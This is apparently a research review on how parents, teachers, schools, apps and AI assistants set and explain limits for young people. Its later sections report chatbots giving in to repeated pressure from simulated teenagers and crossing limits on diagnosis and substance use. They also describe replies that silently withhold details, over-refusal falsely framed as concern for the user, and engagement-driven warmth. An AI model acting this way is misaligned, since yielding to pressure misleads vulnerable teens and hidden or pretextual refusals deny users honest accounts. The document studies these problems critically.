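In *When Do Adolescents Accept or Defy to Maternal Prohibitions?*, Van Petegem, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2017) tested the effects of topic and wording together. They questioned 196 students at a Belgian school (average age 14) and 185 mothers. The students answered the same questions about bans on immoral acts, such as lying and stealing, and about bans on seeing certain friends.

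The students considered moral bans much more legitimate. After the researchers accounted for differences between students, the topic of a ban explained about 43% of the remaining variation in legitimacy and 13% in defiance. Students whose mothers banned more friendships were more defiant about those bans, but students whose mothers imposed more moral bans weren't more defiant about them and were more likely to think their mothers had the right to impose them.

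For both topics, children whose mothers explained their bans and asked for the child's view saw the bans as more legitimate and defied them less. A controlling style was associated with more defiance only when the ban was about friends. Whether students had accepted the rules as their own depended on the style of communication, not the topic.

Only 39% of the school's students took part, and a survey at one moment can't show whether bans provoke defiance or defiance leads to bans. But because each student's answers are compared on two topics, a generally rebellious personality can't explain the difference, since it would make a student defiant about both. Most research on parenting styles lacks this advantage.

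The limits young people accept also change with age. Cole, Maliakkal and colleagues (2021), in *The Differential Effects of Parental Style on Parental Legitimacy*, point out that opinions about parents' authority vary most over acts that mainly put the young person at risk, such as using drugs or alcohol. A 12-year-old may accept a rule about alcohol as a matter of safety but see the same rule as interference at 17.

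According to domain theory, people accept a limit only if they think the person setting it has a right to decide the matter. Explaining to a child why they can't see a friend may make the ban less irritating, but it doesn't give the adult that right in the child's eyes.

### Legitimacy and delinquency

If young people follow rules because they see an adult's authority as legitimate, that perceived legitimacy should help explain why authoritative parents have better-behaved children. *Don't trust anyone over 30* (Trinkner, Cohn and colleagues, 2012) tested this with three surveys of New Hampshire students over 18 months. The sample included nearly 600 students, according to a blog summary, The Dish's *Parental Authoritah* (2012). The researchers measured legitimacy by whether students trusted their parents to decide well and felt obliged to obey them.

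Students saw authoritative parents as more legitimate and authoritarian parents as less legitimate, and those who saw their parents as more legitimate were later less delinquent. In the statistical model, legitimacy accounted for the link between parenting style and changes in delinquency. Trinkner says in the University of New Hampshire's *Controlling Parents More Likely to Have Delinquent Children, UNH Research Shows* that a child who accepts a parent's authority is more likely to follow the rules when the parent isn't there. Rewards and punishments are less useful in that case.

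Permissive parents were the exception. Their children respected their parents' authority less but were no more or less delinquent than others, so legitimacy can't be the whole explanation.

Cole and colleagues returned to the same project with 708 students and analyzed four kinds of misbehavior separately. Each student could report up to three types of act within each kind. In their model, one extra point of legitimacy, on a scale from 1 to 4, multiplies the expected number of types by e^b, where b is the coefficient. For assault, b was −0.77, and e^−0.77 is 0.46, so students one point higher would report 54% fewer types. A whole point is a very large difference, though, because the standard deviation was only 0.4, so the last column shows the reduction for a difference of 0.4 points.

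| Behavior | Coefficient | Reduction for 0.4 points more legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | −0.77 | 27% |
| Theft | −0.58 | 21% |
| Teasing, name-calling and leaving others out | −0.45 | 16% |
| Alcohol and drug use | −0.37 | 14% |

Legitimacy was most weakly linked to alcohol and drug use, as domain theory would predict if many students regarded these as personal matters. Legitimacy accounted for only part of the connection between authoritative parenting and substance use. Permissive parenting was directly associated with more substance use, as in the American research on indulgent homes.

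The order of the surveys supports the proposed explanation, because the students rated their parents' style first, legitimacy six months later and misbehavior six months after that. The results for assault and theft also held when the researchers adjusted for earlier misbehavior and earlier legitimacy, with coefficients of −0.58 and −0.40.

But on the legitimacy questionnaire, students report whether they should do what their parents say even when they disagree. Students who say yes are already describing themselves as obedient, so it isn't surprising that they break fewer rules. Some legal scholars also doubt that feeling obliged to obey is the same as believing an authority is legitimate. A stronger test would be to change how fairly adults make rules and measure whether both legitimacy and behavior change.

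This explanation holds only if the limit-setter has a recognized right to decide and the young person has learned, through their relationship, to trust the limit-setter's judgment.

### Pointing to the effect on others

The psychologist Martin Hoffman was interested in a different kind of acceptance, in which a child follows a rule because she cares about the person it protects. He divided discipline into three kinds. In power assertion, the parent uses force, threats or the loss of privileges. In love withdrawal, the parent shows the child that the parent's affection is at risk. In induction, the parent points out how the child's act affected someone else, for example by telling a boy, "Your friend is crying because you pushed him. You could help him up."

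In Hoffman's account of induction, the parent first applies enough pressure to make the child stop and listen, but not so much that he becomes frightened or angry and thinks only about himself. The parent's explanation then draws his attention to the distress of the child he hurt. Most children feel some of that distress themselves, and it turns into guilt when they see that they caused it. After many such episodes, the child remembers that pushing hurts people but forgets who told him, so he comes to experience the rule as his own.

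In 1967 Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein compared the discipline that several hundred seventh-graders received with measures of their moral development. Among middle-class children, mothers' use of induction was associated with stronger guilt after wrongdoing and more consideration for classmates, while power assertion was associated with less of both. They found few such links among working-class children, so we should be cautious about generalizing the result. In 1996 Julia Krevans and John Gibbs found that children whose parents used induction were more empathic, and that this empathy statistically explained why they were more helpful. Both studies are correlational, and parents may reason more with children who are already kind.

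Induction and psychological control are easy to confuse because both make children feel guilty, but the guilt is about different things. A mother uses induction when she tells her son that his friend is crying, which gives him something true to think about and a way to put things right. If she tells him instead that a loving son wouldn't behave like this, she is using psychological control, and he worries about whether she still loves him.

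Induction requires a truthful explanation of who would be hurt and how, from someone the child will stop and listen to. It works best for moral rules. A parent explaining a curfew can say that she lies awake worrying, but this is already close to inducing the kind of guilt that causes harm.

### Confrontive and coercive power

Baumrind thought much of this research made parents' power look worse than it is. Her 2012 article in *Human Development* distinguished confrontive power from coercive power. A confrontive parent insists on a particular result, gives reasons and is open to negotiation. A coercive parent is arbitrary and domineering, and uses power to show who is in charge. Either might take away a phone, but a confrontive parent does it because the child was using it at two in the morning, and says when it will come back, while a coercive parent does it because the child answered back.

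Baumrind's evidence came from her long-running study of Berkeley families. In 2010 she, Robert Larzelere and Elizabeth Owens compared how 87 sets of parents had treated their children at preschool age with how the children were doing about ten years later. Authoritative and authoritarian parents had both used a good deal of confrontive power, but coercion distinguished the authoritarian parents. Verbal hostility and psychological control were among the most harmful practices, while firm confrontation didn't appear to do damage. Such a small group of mostly educated families can't show that confrontation is harmless everywhere.

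The dispute with self-determination theory is partly about terminology. Grolnick and Pomerantz would count most confrontive discipline as structure. They suggest measuring structure by whether parents enforce a rule, and control by whether they do so without considering the child's input. By those measures, Baumrind's confrontive parents are high in structure and low in control.

Researchers also disagree about what happens when explaining a limit doesn't work. Baumrind believed that a parent must sometimes win a direct confrontation with a young child, however good the explanation was. Her account therefore requires consistency, a right to decide and, unlike the other accounts so far, a way to enforce the decision. The experiments on wording can't test her claim because they end before anyone refuses.

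### What a child learns when protest works

Gerald Patterson and his colleagues in Oregon watched families at home and recorded who did what and what happened next. They were trying to explain the coercive cycle between parents and children.

In a typical episode, a mother tells her son to turn off a game, and he yells. She has had a long day, so she gives him another half hour, and he stops. He has learned that yelling gets rid of a demand, and she has learned that dropping the demand gets rid of the yelling. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, because each of them is rewarded by the end of something unpleasant. The pattern is hard to break because both of them are better off for the next half hour.

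In 1995 James Snyder and Patterson tested the idea by observing mothers with aggressive and non-aggressive children. They used a principle from learning research called the matching law, which in its simplest form is

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are how often someone uses two tactics, and R₁ and R₂ are how often each one pays off. If yelling has ended six quarrels in the boy's favor and asking calmly has ended two, he should yell in about 75% of the quarrels in which he uses either. The children's choices followed roughly this pattern. How well aggression had worked for them also helped predict how much of it they used a week later. The study was small, but it measured the payoff directly, where most parenting research relies on questionnaires.

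*Parental Management* (Larzelere and Patterson, 1990) applied the same approach to delinquency in the Oregon Youth Study. The results supported the hypothesis that low family income and status lead to early delinquency entirely through parents' management skills. The study is weaker evidence about giving in, because management included monitoring as well as discipline.

Giving in occasionally can make protest more persistent than giving in every time. If a father has always given in and then stops, his daughter will notice the first time he refuses. But suppose he has given in to one protest in five, at random. Even if he keeps giving in at that rate, she will meet four refusals in a row about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so she can learn very little from four refusals. She will meet ten in a row about 11% of the time. She therefore has good reason to keep protesting long after he has stopped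 giving in.

Taking a child's objections seriously means sometimes changing a rule, but a parent who changes one under protest may be teaching the child to protest. Parents can avoid this by changing rules in response to good arguments and not to outbursts. For example, a father could move his daughter's curfew because she points out that the last bus now leaves at eleven, but not because she slammed a door, since that would reward the outburst.

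Van Petegem and colleagues, who study adolescents, similarly distinguish negotiation, which they treat as a constructive form of resistance, from defiance, which means rejecting the rule outright or doing the opposite. Flamant and Haerens (2023) found that whether negotiation succeeds depends on how adolescents negotiate, about what, and with whom. Mothers viewed negotiation more negatively if they held strongly authoritarian beliefs or if their own parents had used psychological control. A teenager with such a mother may find that reasonable arguments don't work, and on Patterson's account she would then have little reason to prefer them to yelling.

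Patterson's explanation depends more than any of the others on a continuing relationship, because the training happens over many episodes between people who remember the earlier ones. It also implies that everyone who can grant the request needs to be consistent. If a girl's mother enforces the curfew but her father doesn't, the girl will learn to take her protests to her father.

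## Does the pattern hold for teachers, schools and software?

A teacher's clear rules seem to help children about as much as a parent's do, even though the teacher didn't raise them, usually knows them for only a year, and has a whole class to think about. This suggests that the benefit of limits doesn't depend entirely on a parent's love or a long shared history. The evidence is much thinner for software, where researchers have mostly asked families which app they preferred.

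### Teachers

*Are Effective Teachers Like Good Parents?* (Wentzel, 2002) used Baumrind's dimensions to describe teachers. The study drew on 452 sixth-graders at two suburban middle schools and covered how far their teachers controlled the class, expected mature behavior, communicated democratically, cared for students, and set an example of motivation.

High expectations consistently predicted students' goals and their interest in the class. Negative feedback, which Wentzel treated as a lack of nurturance, was the most consistent predictor of poor grades and poor behavior. This resembles Pinquart's finding that harshness has some of the strongest links with children's problems. Wentzel's results were the same for boys and girls, and for African American and European American students. But they are correlational, and poor behavior may lead to negative feedback, since almost any teacher will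 criticize a student who disrupts lessons more often.

Joan Walker compared three fifth-grade mathematics classes in 2008 and found that the most academically and socially competent students were in the authoritative teacher's class. But the study had only one teacher for each style, so it can't separate the effects of the style from those of the individual teacher.

Much better evidence comes from intervention studies, in which researchers trained or directed some teachers to provide more structure. *A meta-analysis of teachers’ provision of structure in the classroom* (Patall, Yates and colleagues, 2023) combined 46 of these studies with 165 correlational ones. The last column below gives the difference, in standard deviations, between those teachers' students and other teachers' students. An asterisk marks figures that are not distinguishable from zero.

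| Outcome | Correlation with structure | Effect of adding structure |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Belief in one's own competence | 0.22 | 0.26* |
| Disengagement | −0.08* | −0.34 |

The correlation of 0.11 between teachers' structure and achievement is the same as Pinquart's figure for parents' behavioural control. The intervention effect of 0.33 means about 63 of every 100 students whose teachers added structure would do better than the typical student whose teacher didn't. If the classes were alike at the start, this difference can't be due to some teachers having easier classes.

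Some of the benefit may not come from limits, because Patall and colleagues define structure to include well-organized lessons and useful feedback as well as rules. The interventions had a positive but imprecise effect on competence, so they give only uncertain support to self-determination theory's claim that structure works by making children feel competent.

Patall and colleagues advise teachers to focus on what they can do in advance and to keep the controlling side of structure to a minimum. They cite observational research from the 1970s and 1980s in which effective teachers differed little from less effective ones in how they reacted to misbehavior, but told students beforehand what they expected and walked around checking on progress. An assistant could do something similar by telling a student at the start of an essay project that it will comment on her drafts but won't write them,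 so that she doesn't first learn this the night before the deadline.

### Whole schools

Many of the adults who enforce a school's rules hardly know the students. Dewey Cornell and his colleagues at the University of Virginia have applied Baumrind's idea to whole schools. They call a school authoritative if its students report that adults care about them and treat them with respect (support) and that the rules are strict but fair (structure).

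*Authoritative School Discipline* (Gregory, Cornell and Shih, 2010) used surveys of more than 7,300 ninth-graders and 2,900 teachers in 290 Virginia high schools. Structure and support were each associated with less bullying and victimization after adjusting for school size and the shares of low-income and minority students. The standardized coefficients ranged from −0.04 to −0.12.

For victimization, the coefficients were −0.04 for structure and −0.07 for support. Students had experienced an average of 1.34 of seven kinds of victimization, such as theft or physical attack, in the past year, with a standard deviation of 1.49. A school one standard deviation above average on both structure and support would therefore have about 0.16 fewer kinds per student (0.11 × 1.49), or 12% less than average. That reduction would be worthwhile if structure and support caused it.

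Nearly all the variation in victimization was between students at the same school, and only 1.5% was between schools. Structure and support accounted for half of that 1.5%, or less than 1% of the total.

Students who have been beaten up at school are likely to say that it doesn't enforce its rules, which could bias results based only on students' reports. Teachers also reported less bullying in the schools that students rated as structured and supportive, which partly addresses this problem. Gregory and colleagues still describe their study as correlational.

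The scale also measures a favorable kind of strictness. It covers whether the rules are fair and whether adults enforce them, but not suspensions or expulsions. This may be why strictness looks more useful here than in the Spanish studies of indulgent parents, which often measured strictness by scolding and punishment.

Cornell, Shukla and Konold (2015), in *Peer Victimization and Authoritative School Climate*, found similar links among 39,364 seventh- and eighth-graders in 423 schools. The Virginia School Climate Survey's *Authoritative Schools Have Less Teasing and Bullying* compares four types of school, using data from the same students and 9,134 teachers. Authoritative schools had less teasing and bullying than authoritarian, disengaged or permissive ones. The comparison with permissive schools is especially useful because they were also above the median for support but had weaker rules.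 However, support and structure tend to go together, so the permissive schools may also have been a little less supportive.

In *The longitudinal relationship of school climate with adolescent social and emotional health* (2021), Wong, Dosanjh and colleagues asked 1,114 Los Angeles students about their well-being in ninth and eleventh grades and about their school in tenth grade. In eleventh grade, students who had described their school as authoritative had more confidence in their abilities (by 0.37 standard deviations) and fewer symptoms of depression (by 0.21) than those who had described an average school, after adjusting for how they were doing in ninth grade.

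They also account for the students' descriptions of their parents' style. An authoritative school was therefore associated with better outcomes among teenagers with similar parenting at home, which gives some reason to hope that the way a non-parent sets limits can matter. But Wong and colleagues relied on each student's impression of the school, and an unhappy student may view both her parents and her teachers negatively.

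The study provides little evidence about permissive schools, because only about 35 students described a school with high support and low structure. The students had all applied to high-performing schools that admitted people by lottery, and the winners later reported slightly more structure than the losers. Using the lottery could have brought the study closer to showing causation, but the analysis of school climate pooled winners and losers, so it is observational.

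### Warm demanders

American educators use the term "warm demander" for something like an authoritative teacher. Judith Kleinfeld introduced it in the 1970s, in work on teachers of Native Alaskan students. ASCD's *The Teacher as Warm Demander* defines it as a stance that combines warmth with "a nonnegotiable demand for student effort and mutual respect". A warm demander who gets a half-finished essay might hand it back, say that she knows the student can do better, and stay after school to help him finish.

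Most of the evidence is descriptive. The University of Virginia notes that support for warm demanders had come mainly from small qualitative studies of classrooms where the teacher and most of the students were African American. A larger study, *Warmth and Demand*, covered 634 teachers of fourth- and fifth-graders. Students' achievement grew more where they saw their teacher as demanding, meaning that she challenged them and kept control of the class. This finding is correlational, and the study tests demandingness more clearly than whether warmth and demands work better together.

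*Warm and demanding teacher practices reviewed from an interpersonal perspective* found only nine empirical case studies. The teachers in them were often both warm and firm, but many of their everyday exchanges with students were not warm at all. Perhaps students don't mind when a teacher sharply tells them to sit down if they have learned over months that she cares about them. An assistant that meets a 14-year-old for the first time hasn't built up that goodwill, so copying the sharpness would be unwise.

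### Rules about screens

Parents' rules about media are more like limits set by software, because a device can enforce them. Researchers use the term "parental mediation" to cover both limiting what children watch or do and for how long (restrictive mediation) and talking with them about it (active mediation). Parents can also monitor what their children do online.

Restriction seems to reduce screen time. Medical Xpress (2024) describes research by the pediatrician Jason Nagata and colleagues, in which tweens and young teens used screens less if their parents tracked and limited their use. But less screen time doesn't necessarily mean less risk. *Protection or Punishment?* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 215 parents and their teenagers in which more parental control was associated with more online risks, though parents may tighten the rules after something has gone wrong.

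Several studies that Wang and colleagues review found that conflict between parents and children depended less on whether parents restricted, monitored or discussed than on how they did it. A parent can restrict a game while giving a convincing reason and listening to objections, or "discuss" it by making the child feel guilty, so discussion isn't always better than restriction. These findings are consistent with the British experiment on the wording of a phone restriction.

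The form of the rule also matters. *Not at the Dinner Table* (2016) found that children could more easily follow rules that ban an activity, such as using social media, than rules about context, such as no texting during meals. A child can decide once to stay off a banned app, but following a mealtime rule means resisting every interesting message that arrives during dinner.

Yet families may not want to keep a rule that is easy to follow. In the UK government's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), families of 13- to 17-year-olds tried several restrictions. Compliance was high when apps were removed altogether, and some participants felt calmer and concentrated better, but the restriction disrupted their social lives and participants widely considered it too strict to keep up. Families were most likely to say they would continue with an overnight restriction, although many teenagers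 got around it by using social media earlier or later.

### An app built on authoritative parenting

Most parental-control apps are closer to authoritarian parenting because they block things and explain little. Wang and colleagues examined 58 such apps and 3,264 reviews of them by parents and children. The apps differed in how finely parents could adjust the limits, how much they told the child, and whether they helped the family talk. Wang and colleagues recommend loosening restrictions as children develop the skills to manage without them.

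Dumaru, Perry and Al-Ameen (2025), in *Authoritative by Design*, tested the closest thing so far to authoritative software. Their app let children earn screen time by doing chores, encouraged productive apps and offline activities, and had a chat feature where parents and children could agree on rules. A three-week field study of 15 parent-child pairs compared it with an app that only imposed restrictions.

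The participants preferred the authoritative app. They said it led to fewer conflicts and better conversations about screen time, and that it made children more accountable and better at regulating themselves. These are participants' impressions, not counts of arguments or measures of self-control. Families who know that researchers built an app may also want to be kind about it.

Children would probably prefer almost any friendly app to one that just locks their phone, even an app with no limits. Because the study had no permissive app, it can't show that the limits contributed anything. It also can't show which feature people liked. Earning time through chores, for example, is a reward scheme that a family could use without ever discussing a rule.

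Other studies by the same group have similar limits. Atashpanjeh, Dumaru and Al-Ameen (2026), in *From Restriction to Reasoning*, wrote stories explaining the screen-time limits and content filters in Google's Family Link, and interviewed 18 children aged 8 to 12 about them. The children appreciated having clear reasons. The stories relied partly on fear of the consequences of unregulated use, though the child-development experts who helped write them also insisted on positive framing. Dumaru, Atashpanjeh and Al-Ameen (2024), in *It's hard for him to make choices sometimes and he needs guidance*, compared a redesigned parental control with a standard one in an online study of 156 people, and again reported what parents appreciated.

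Younger children have tried setting their own limits. Meevee's *Can giving children more control reduce screen-time battles?*, a company blog post, describes Alexis Hiniker and colleagues' three-week study of 24 families with children aged 3 to 5. The children used a video app to choose beforehand how long to watch and what to do afterward. The app mainly helped them remember the limit they had set, and many were able to stop on their own.

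### Robots with different manners

Very few experiments have tested how children respond to a machine with a strict, warm or explanatory style. The closest ones vary how a robot tutor reacts to right and wrong answers, but they don't test how a machine should refuse a child something.

de Haas, Vogt and Krahmer (2020), in *The Effects of Feedback on Children's Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, had 72 five-year-olds learn 18 English animal names from a humanoid robot over three sessions. In one session the robot used feedback that student teachers had preferred. It varied its praise, pointed out mistakes and let the child try again. In another it repeated "Well done!" or "Too bad" and moved on, and in a third it gave no feedback. Children tended to be more engaged with the preferred feedback, but they learned about the same number of words in every session.

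An earlier experiment by de Haas and colleagues came closer to testing authority. The robot gave four-year-olds feedback like an adult's, feedback like another child's, or no feedback. The children's learning and eye contact did not differ between the three conditions, though they met the robot only once.

van Minkelen, Gruson and colleagues (2020), in *Using self-determination theory in social robots to increase motivation*, programmed a robot to support preschoolers' autonomy, competence and relatedness. The children engaged with the task more strongly and for longer, but again without a significant gain in learning. An appealing machine can even get in the way. de Haas and colleagues describe a study by Kennedy's team in which a highly engaging robot distracted children so much that they learned less.

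People may also be less willing to accept authority from a machine. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews research with mixed results, but in one experiment people protested more when a robot, rather than a human, told them to do a tedious task, and in another they were less willing to comply with punishments from a robot. This reluctance matters more when an assistant suggests that a student take a break or talk to her mother than when it declines to write her essay, because the refusal takes effect whether or not she accepts its authority.

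### As the relationship gets thinner

The benefits of structure hold up well when teachers provide it instead of parents, and the intervention studies make it likely that the structure itself helps. The painting experiment, in which an experimenter set the rules, suggests that giving reasons may require even less of a relationship. Neither result depends on a parent's love. But teachers can see what their students are doing and will see them again the next day, so the research on teachers can't show whether structure would work without those advantages.

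The findings on parental warmth are harder to apply to other settings. Supportive schools have less bullying and happier students, but the friendlier robots mostly held children's attention without teaching them more. Chatbots might have stronger effects than these robots, good or bad, because they can hold a real conversation and some teenagers become attached to them.

A more distant relationship could also make some limits easier to keep. In *One Style Does Not Regulate All*, Shahid, Agarwal and Vashistha (2025) applied Baumrind's styles to people who run WhatsApp groups in India and Bangladesh, interviewing 32 of them. Those running groups of family and friends were often permissive, because deleting a cousin's false rumor could start a quarrel. The authoritative ones, who set rules and explained their decisions, mostly ran school, work and other groups whose members were less close.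 The study didn't test which style worked best. But an assistant, like the organizer of a school group, can refuse a 14-year-old's request without risking a family quarrel.

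## How does an assistant differ from a parent?

An assistant can copy the way a good parent explains a limit much more easily than it can copy a parent's warmth. It can give a reason and keep to a rule without knowing the child. But when a mother tells her 14-year-old son that she will always be there for him, he can judge the promise by how she has cared for him all his life. An assistant can say the same thing to anyone within a minute, and a teenager who badly wants to hear it may come to depend on the assistant.

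### Eight differences

The table shows how each difference affects the argument for borrowing explained limits, or warmth, from the research on parents.

| How an assistant differs from a parent | Case for explained limits | Case for warmth |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't raise the child | Slightly weaker | Much weaker |
| It sees only what the user types or uploads | Weaker | Weaker |
| It can't follow up or impose consequences | Weaker | Weaker |
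| The user can leave for another product | Weaker for limits, stronger for explaining them | Slightly stronger |
| It has no natural authority | Weaker for rules about the user's own life | Little change |
| Its owner may gain from longer use | Slightly weaker | Much weaker |
| It doesn't tire or lose its temper | Stronger | Weaker |
| It can apply a rule alike every time | Stronger, if it really does | Little change |

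The painting experiment and the research on teachers suggest that explained limits work almost as well without a shared past. Warmth depends much more on that past, because a girl can judge her father's affection by what he has done for her, while an assistant can offer her only words.

An assistant sees only text, which makes it harder to comfort a teenager and to explain a limit. If a 15-year-old types "I can't do this anymore," he may be frustrated with algebra or thinking about suicide. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers. Those without special instructions for teenage users failed in 52% of the cases with indirect signs of suicide risk. An assistant can't comfort someone whose distress it has missed. It may also give a reason that doesn't fit, such as warning a boy about overdoses when he is sorting his grandmother's pills.

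A parent can ask the next morning whether a child talked to the school counselor, and can enforce a limit by keeping the child home on Friday night. An assistant usually can't follow up unless the user comes back. It can refuse a request, but it can't enforce its advice to take a break or tell an adult. It can only give the user a reason to follow it.

A teenager can also open a different chatbot in seconds. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025) warns that when some companies protect teenagers less than others, teenagers will find the product with the weakest protections. A refusal may therefore only send the request to another chatbot, which makes any limit less valuable but the explanation more valuable. A girl who has learned why a three-day fast is dangerous will still know it when another chatbot writes her a plan for one. Some warmth helps too, since she may leave before she finishes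 reading a cold explanation.

An assistant lacks a parent's natural authority, but this matters less when it refuses a request, because most refusals concern only what the assistant itself will do. It becomes a problem when the assistant sets rules about a teenager's friends, clothes or bedtime, which teenagers often think even their parents shouldn't control.

The interests of the company that owns the assistant are a more serious problem. Parents have succeeded when their child needs them less, but a company may earn more when a user stays longer. NYU Stern points out that friendliness drives engagement and revenue. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a more muted tone in August 2025, users complained so much that the company partly restored the previous model within 24 hours. Zhao argues in *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence* that large platforms still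 make money from children's attention while changing little about their basic design. A company therefore has a reason to make its assistant warmer than is good for a child. It may also refuse too much because it fears lawsuits, and then falsely present the refusal as concern for the user.

A company can also change or withdraw its product. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examined what people wrote after losing access to a chatbot. People who had seen it as a partner or family member described grief and heartbreak, while those who had seen it more as a service were mostly frustrated.

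An assistant's patience helps it keep limits, because it never gives in out of tiredness as the mother in Patterson's account does. But endless patience can also make a relationship with software too easy, because it has none of the limits that come from a friend needing sleep. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults with AI partners said they became more invested because the AI was always available and they didn't feel guilty about burdening it.

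Finally, chatbots often apply rules inconsistently, although software could apply them identically to everyone. In *SAFE-Teen*, chatbots crossed limits on diagnosis, medication and substance use more often when the simulated teenager kept pressing. One chatbot declined to diagnose a teenager who accepted its answer, but gave a diagnosis after repeated pushback. A real teenager would learn that pushing works, just as children do when their parents give in. Developers therefore have to build in consistency and test for it.

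### How people react to refusals

Experiments with adults show that the wording of a refusal matters, although people like even a well-worded refusal less than getting what they asked for. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 Americans rate 3,840 replies, ranging from flat refusal to full help, to requests that could be innocent or harmful. Flat refusals did worst, while giving a reason or offering a safer alternative did better. Giving a reason also made the chatbot seem more open about its decisions.

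The most popular kind of refusal in Zheng and colleagues' study was partial compliance, which reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. In their version, the chatbot gives general information but leaves out the usable details without saying so. A 16-year-old who asks about mixing alcohol with her medication and gets a vague reply may assume that she has heard everything important. She also can't learn the rule the chatbot is following, because it hasn't told her that there is one.

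How well a reply matched people's expectations explained more of their reactions than any other factor in the study. Participants rated the match after reading the reply, so their ratings may partly reflect whether they liked the reply. Still, the finding gives companies a reason to tell users in advance what an assistant won't do.

Explanations also seem to lose their effect when people hear them too often. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults a series of 18 questions and answers. Depending on the group, the AI refused none, two or four of the questions, with or without a short reason. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

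| Refusals among 18 questions | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The improvement with four refusals was not statistically significant. The AI gave only two stock reasons, that it lacked information or had found conflicting information, so people who saw each one twice may have stopped taking them seriously. People may also react differently when the reason is safety rather than a lack of knowledge. Still, the result suggests that over-refusal may also weaken the explanations for the refusals that matter.

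Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a limit is right. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people preferred full help even when they were playing someone with a harmful aim. In Nahar and colleagues' study, participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones.

Both experiments used adults. The closest evidence from teenagers is the British study of a mother restricting a phone app, in which giving choices and reasons reduced the urge to defy her. That result is consistent with the experiments, but a teenager may react differently to a reason from a chatbot than to one from her mother.

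### What parents and psychologists want

Adults who care for young people also dislike abrupt refusals. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. The participants read excerpts from conversations that people aged 13 to 21 had donated from Character.ai, a platform where users chat with invented characters.

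The participants worried that a blunt refusal would frustrate teenagers or make them curious enough to look elsewhere. They preferred what Yu and colleagues call soft stops. If a romantic story goes too far, for example, the character could remember his honor and leave the room. They also wanted the AI to ask about the young person's goals and feelings before giving advice.

Using a plot change to end a sexual scene spares a minor embarrassment, but like a vague answer, it can leave the limit unclear. A 13-year-old may think the story has just taken a turn and try the scene again. To be gentle and still provide structure, the assistant could have the character leave the room, then say outside the story that it doesn't write sexual scenes with users under 18.

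Parents and experts disagreed most about when to alert parents. The experts generally wanted alerts only in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm, because teenagers who feel watched may stop talking. Many parents also wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters, and one parent wanted to know about even the most minor conversation.

Parents and experts also judged danger differently. Parents often called a conversation high-risk after a single mention of suicide or a single flirtatious remark, while experts looked for repetition and escalation. Parents tended to favor replies that supported the family's values, and experts favored replies that offered several points of view. The two groups could therefore reach opposite decisions about a girl who says once that she likes another girl.

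The study is a good source of ideas, but it did not test them. All the interviewees were American adults who volunteered through a recruitment website, and nobody asked teenagers whether they would prefer the soft stops.

### Two ways to comfort a 12-year-old

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) asked young people about a chatbot's manner. In their preregistered online experiment, 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, read two short conversations in random order. In both, a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encourages the student to speak up.

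One chatbot used a relational style. It said that it cared, was proud of the student and was always there to listen. The other used what Kim and colleagues call a transparent style. It pointed out that AI doesn't experience feelings and talked about what many students find helpful. The conversations were almost the same length, at 175 and 179 words.

Among the 253 young people who chose one or both of the chatbots, 67% preferred the relational one, 14% preferred the transparent one and 19% liked them equally. These percentages exclude another 27 young people who didn't want to talk to either. Among 264 parents, the figures were 53%, 29% and 18%. Parents were more cautious, but just over half still chose the relational chatbot for their child.

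| Young people's average rating, from 1 to 5 | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Likable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Young people may well have found the transparent chatbot less helpful. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two styles seemed similarly helpful, because the difference was not statistically significant in their model, but this is doubtful. The gap in helpfulness was 0.41, larger than the 0.31 gap in trust, which was significant. Given the number of participants and the spread of their ratings, a plain comparison of the averages would put the helpfulness gap at least three standard errors from zero, and two is usually enough for significance. The model probably gave a different result because of how it adjusted for characteristics such as age.

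Young people who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the transparent one (46.6 against 51.9, on a scale where 50 is average and 10 points is one standard deviation). They also reported more stress (55.8 against 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9). Their friendships were worse than those of young people who liked both chatbots equally. The groups did not differ significantly in depression and differed only weakly in social isolation.

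Kim and colleagues describe the relational style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents. That is fair relative to those who preferred the transparent chatbot, but two-thirds of the adolescents preferred the relational style, and their average anxiety was close to normal. The unusual group was the 35 or so who preferred the transparent chatbot, and they were less anxious than average. It is also unclear whether loneliness makes people see software as human. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who wanted more social connection saw their chatbot as more human, but lonelier people did not.

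Reading a conversation for a minute is also very different from having one every night, and neither chatbot refused anything. The experiment therefore can't show whether young people would become dependent on the relational chatbot or accept a limit more readily from it.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

The best evidence on dependence comes from adults. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same language model. The versions ranged from cold and formal to highly "relationship-seeking", with jokes, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest. Participants talked to their version about either personal matters or government policy for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

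The table gives the difference between the relationship-seeking versions and the colder ones, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
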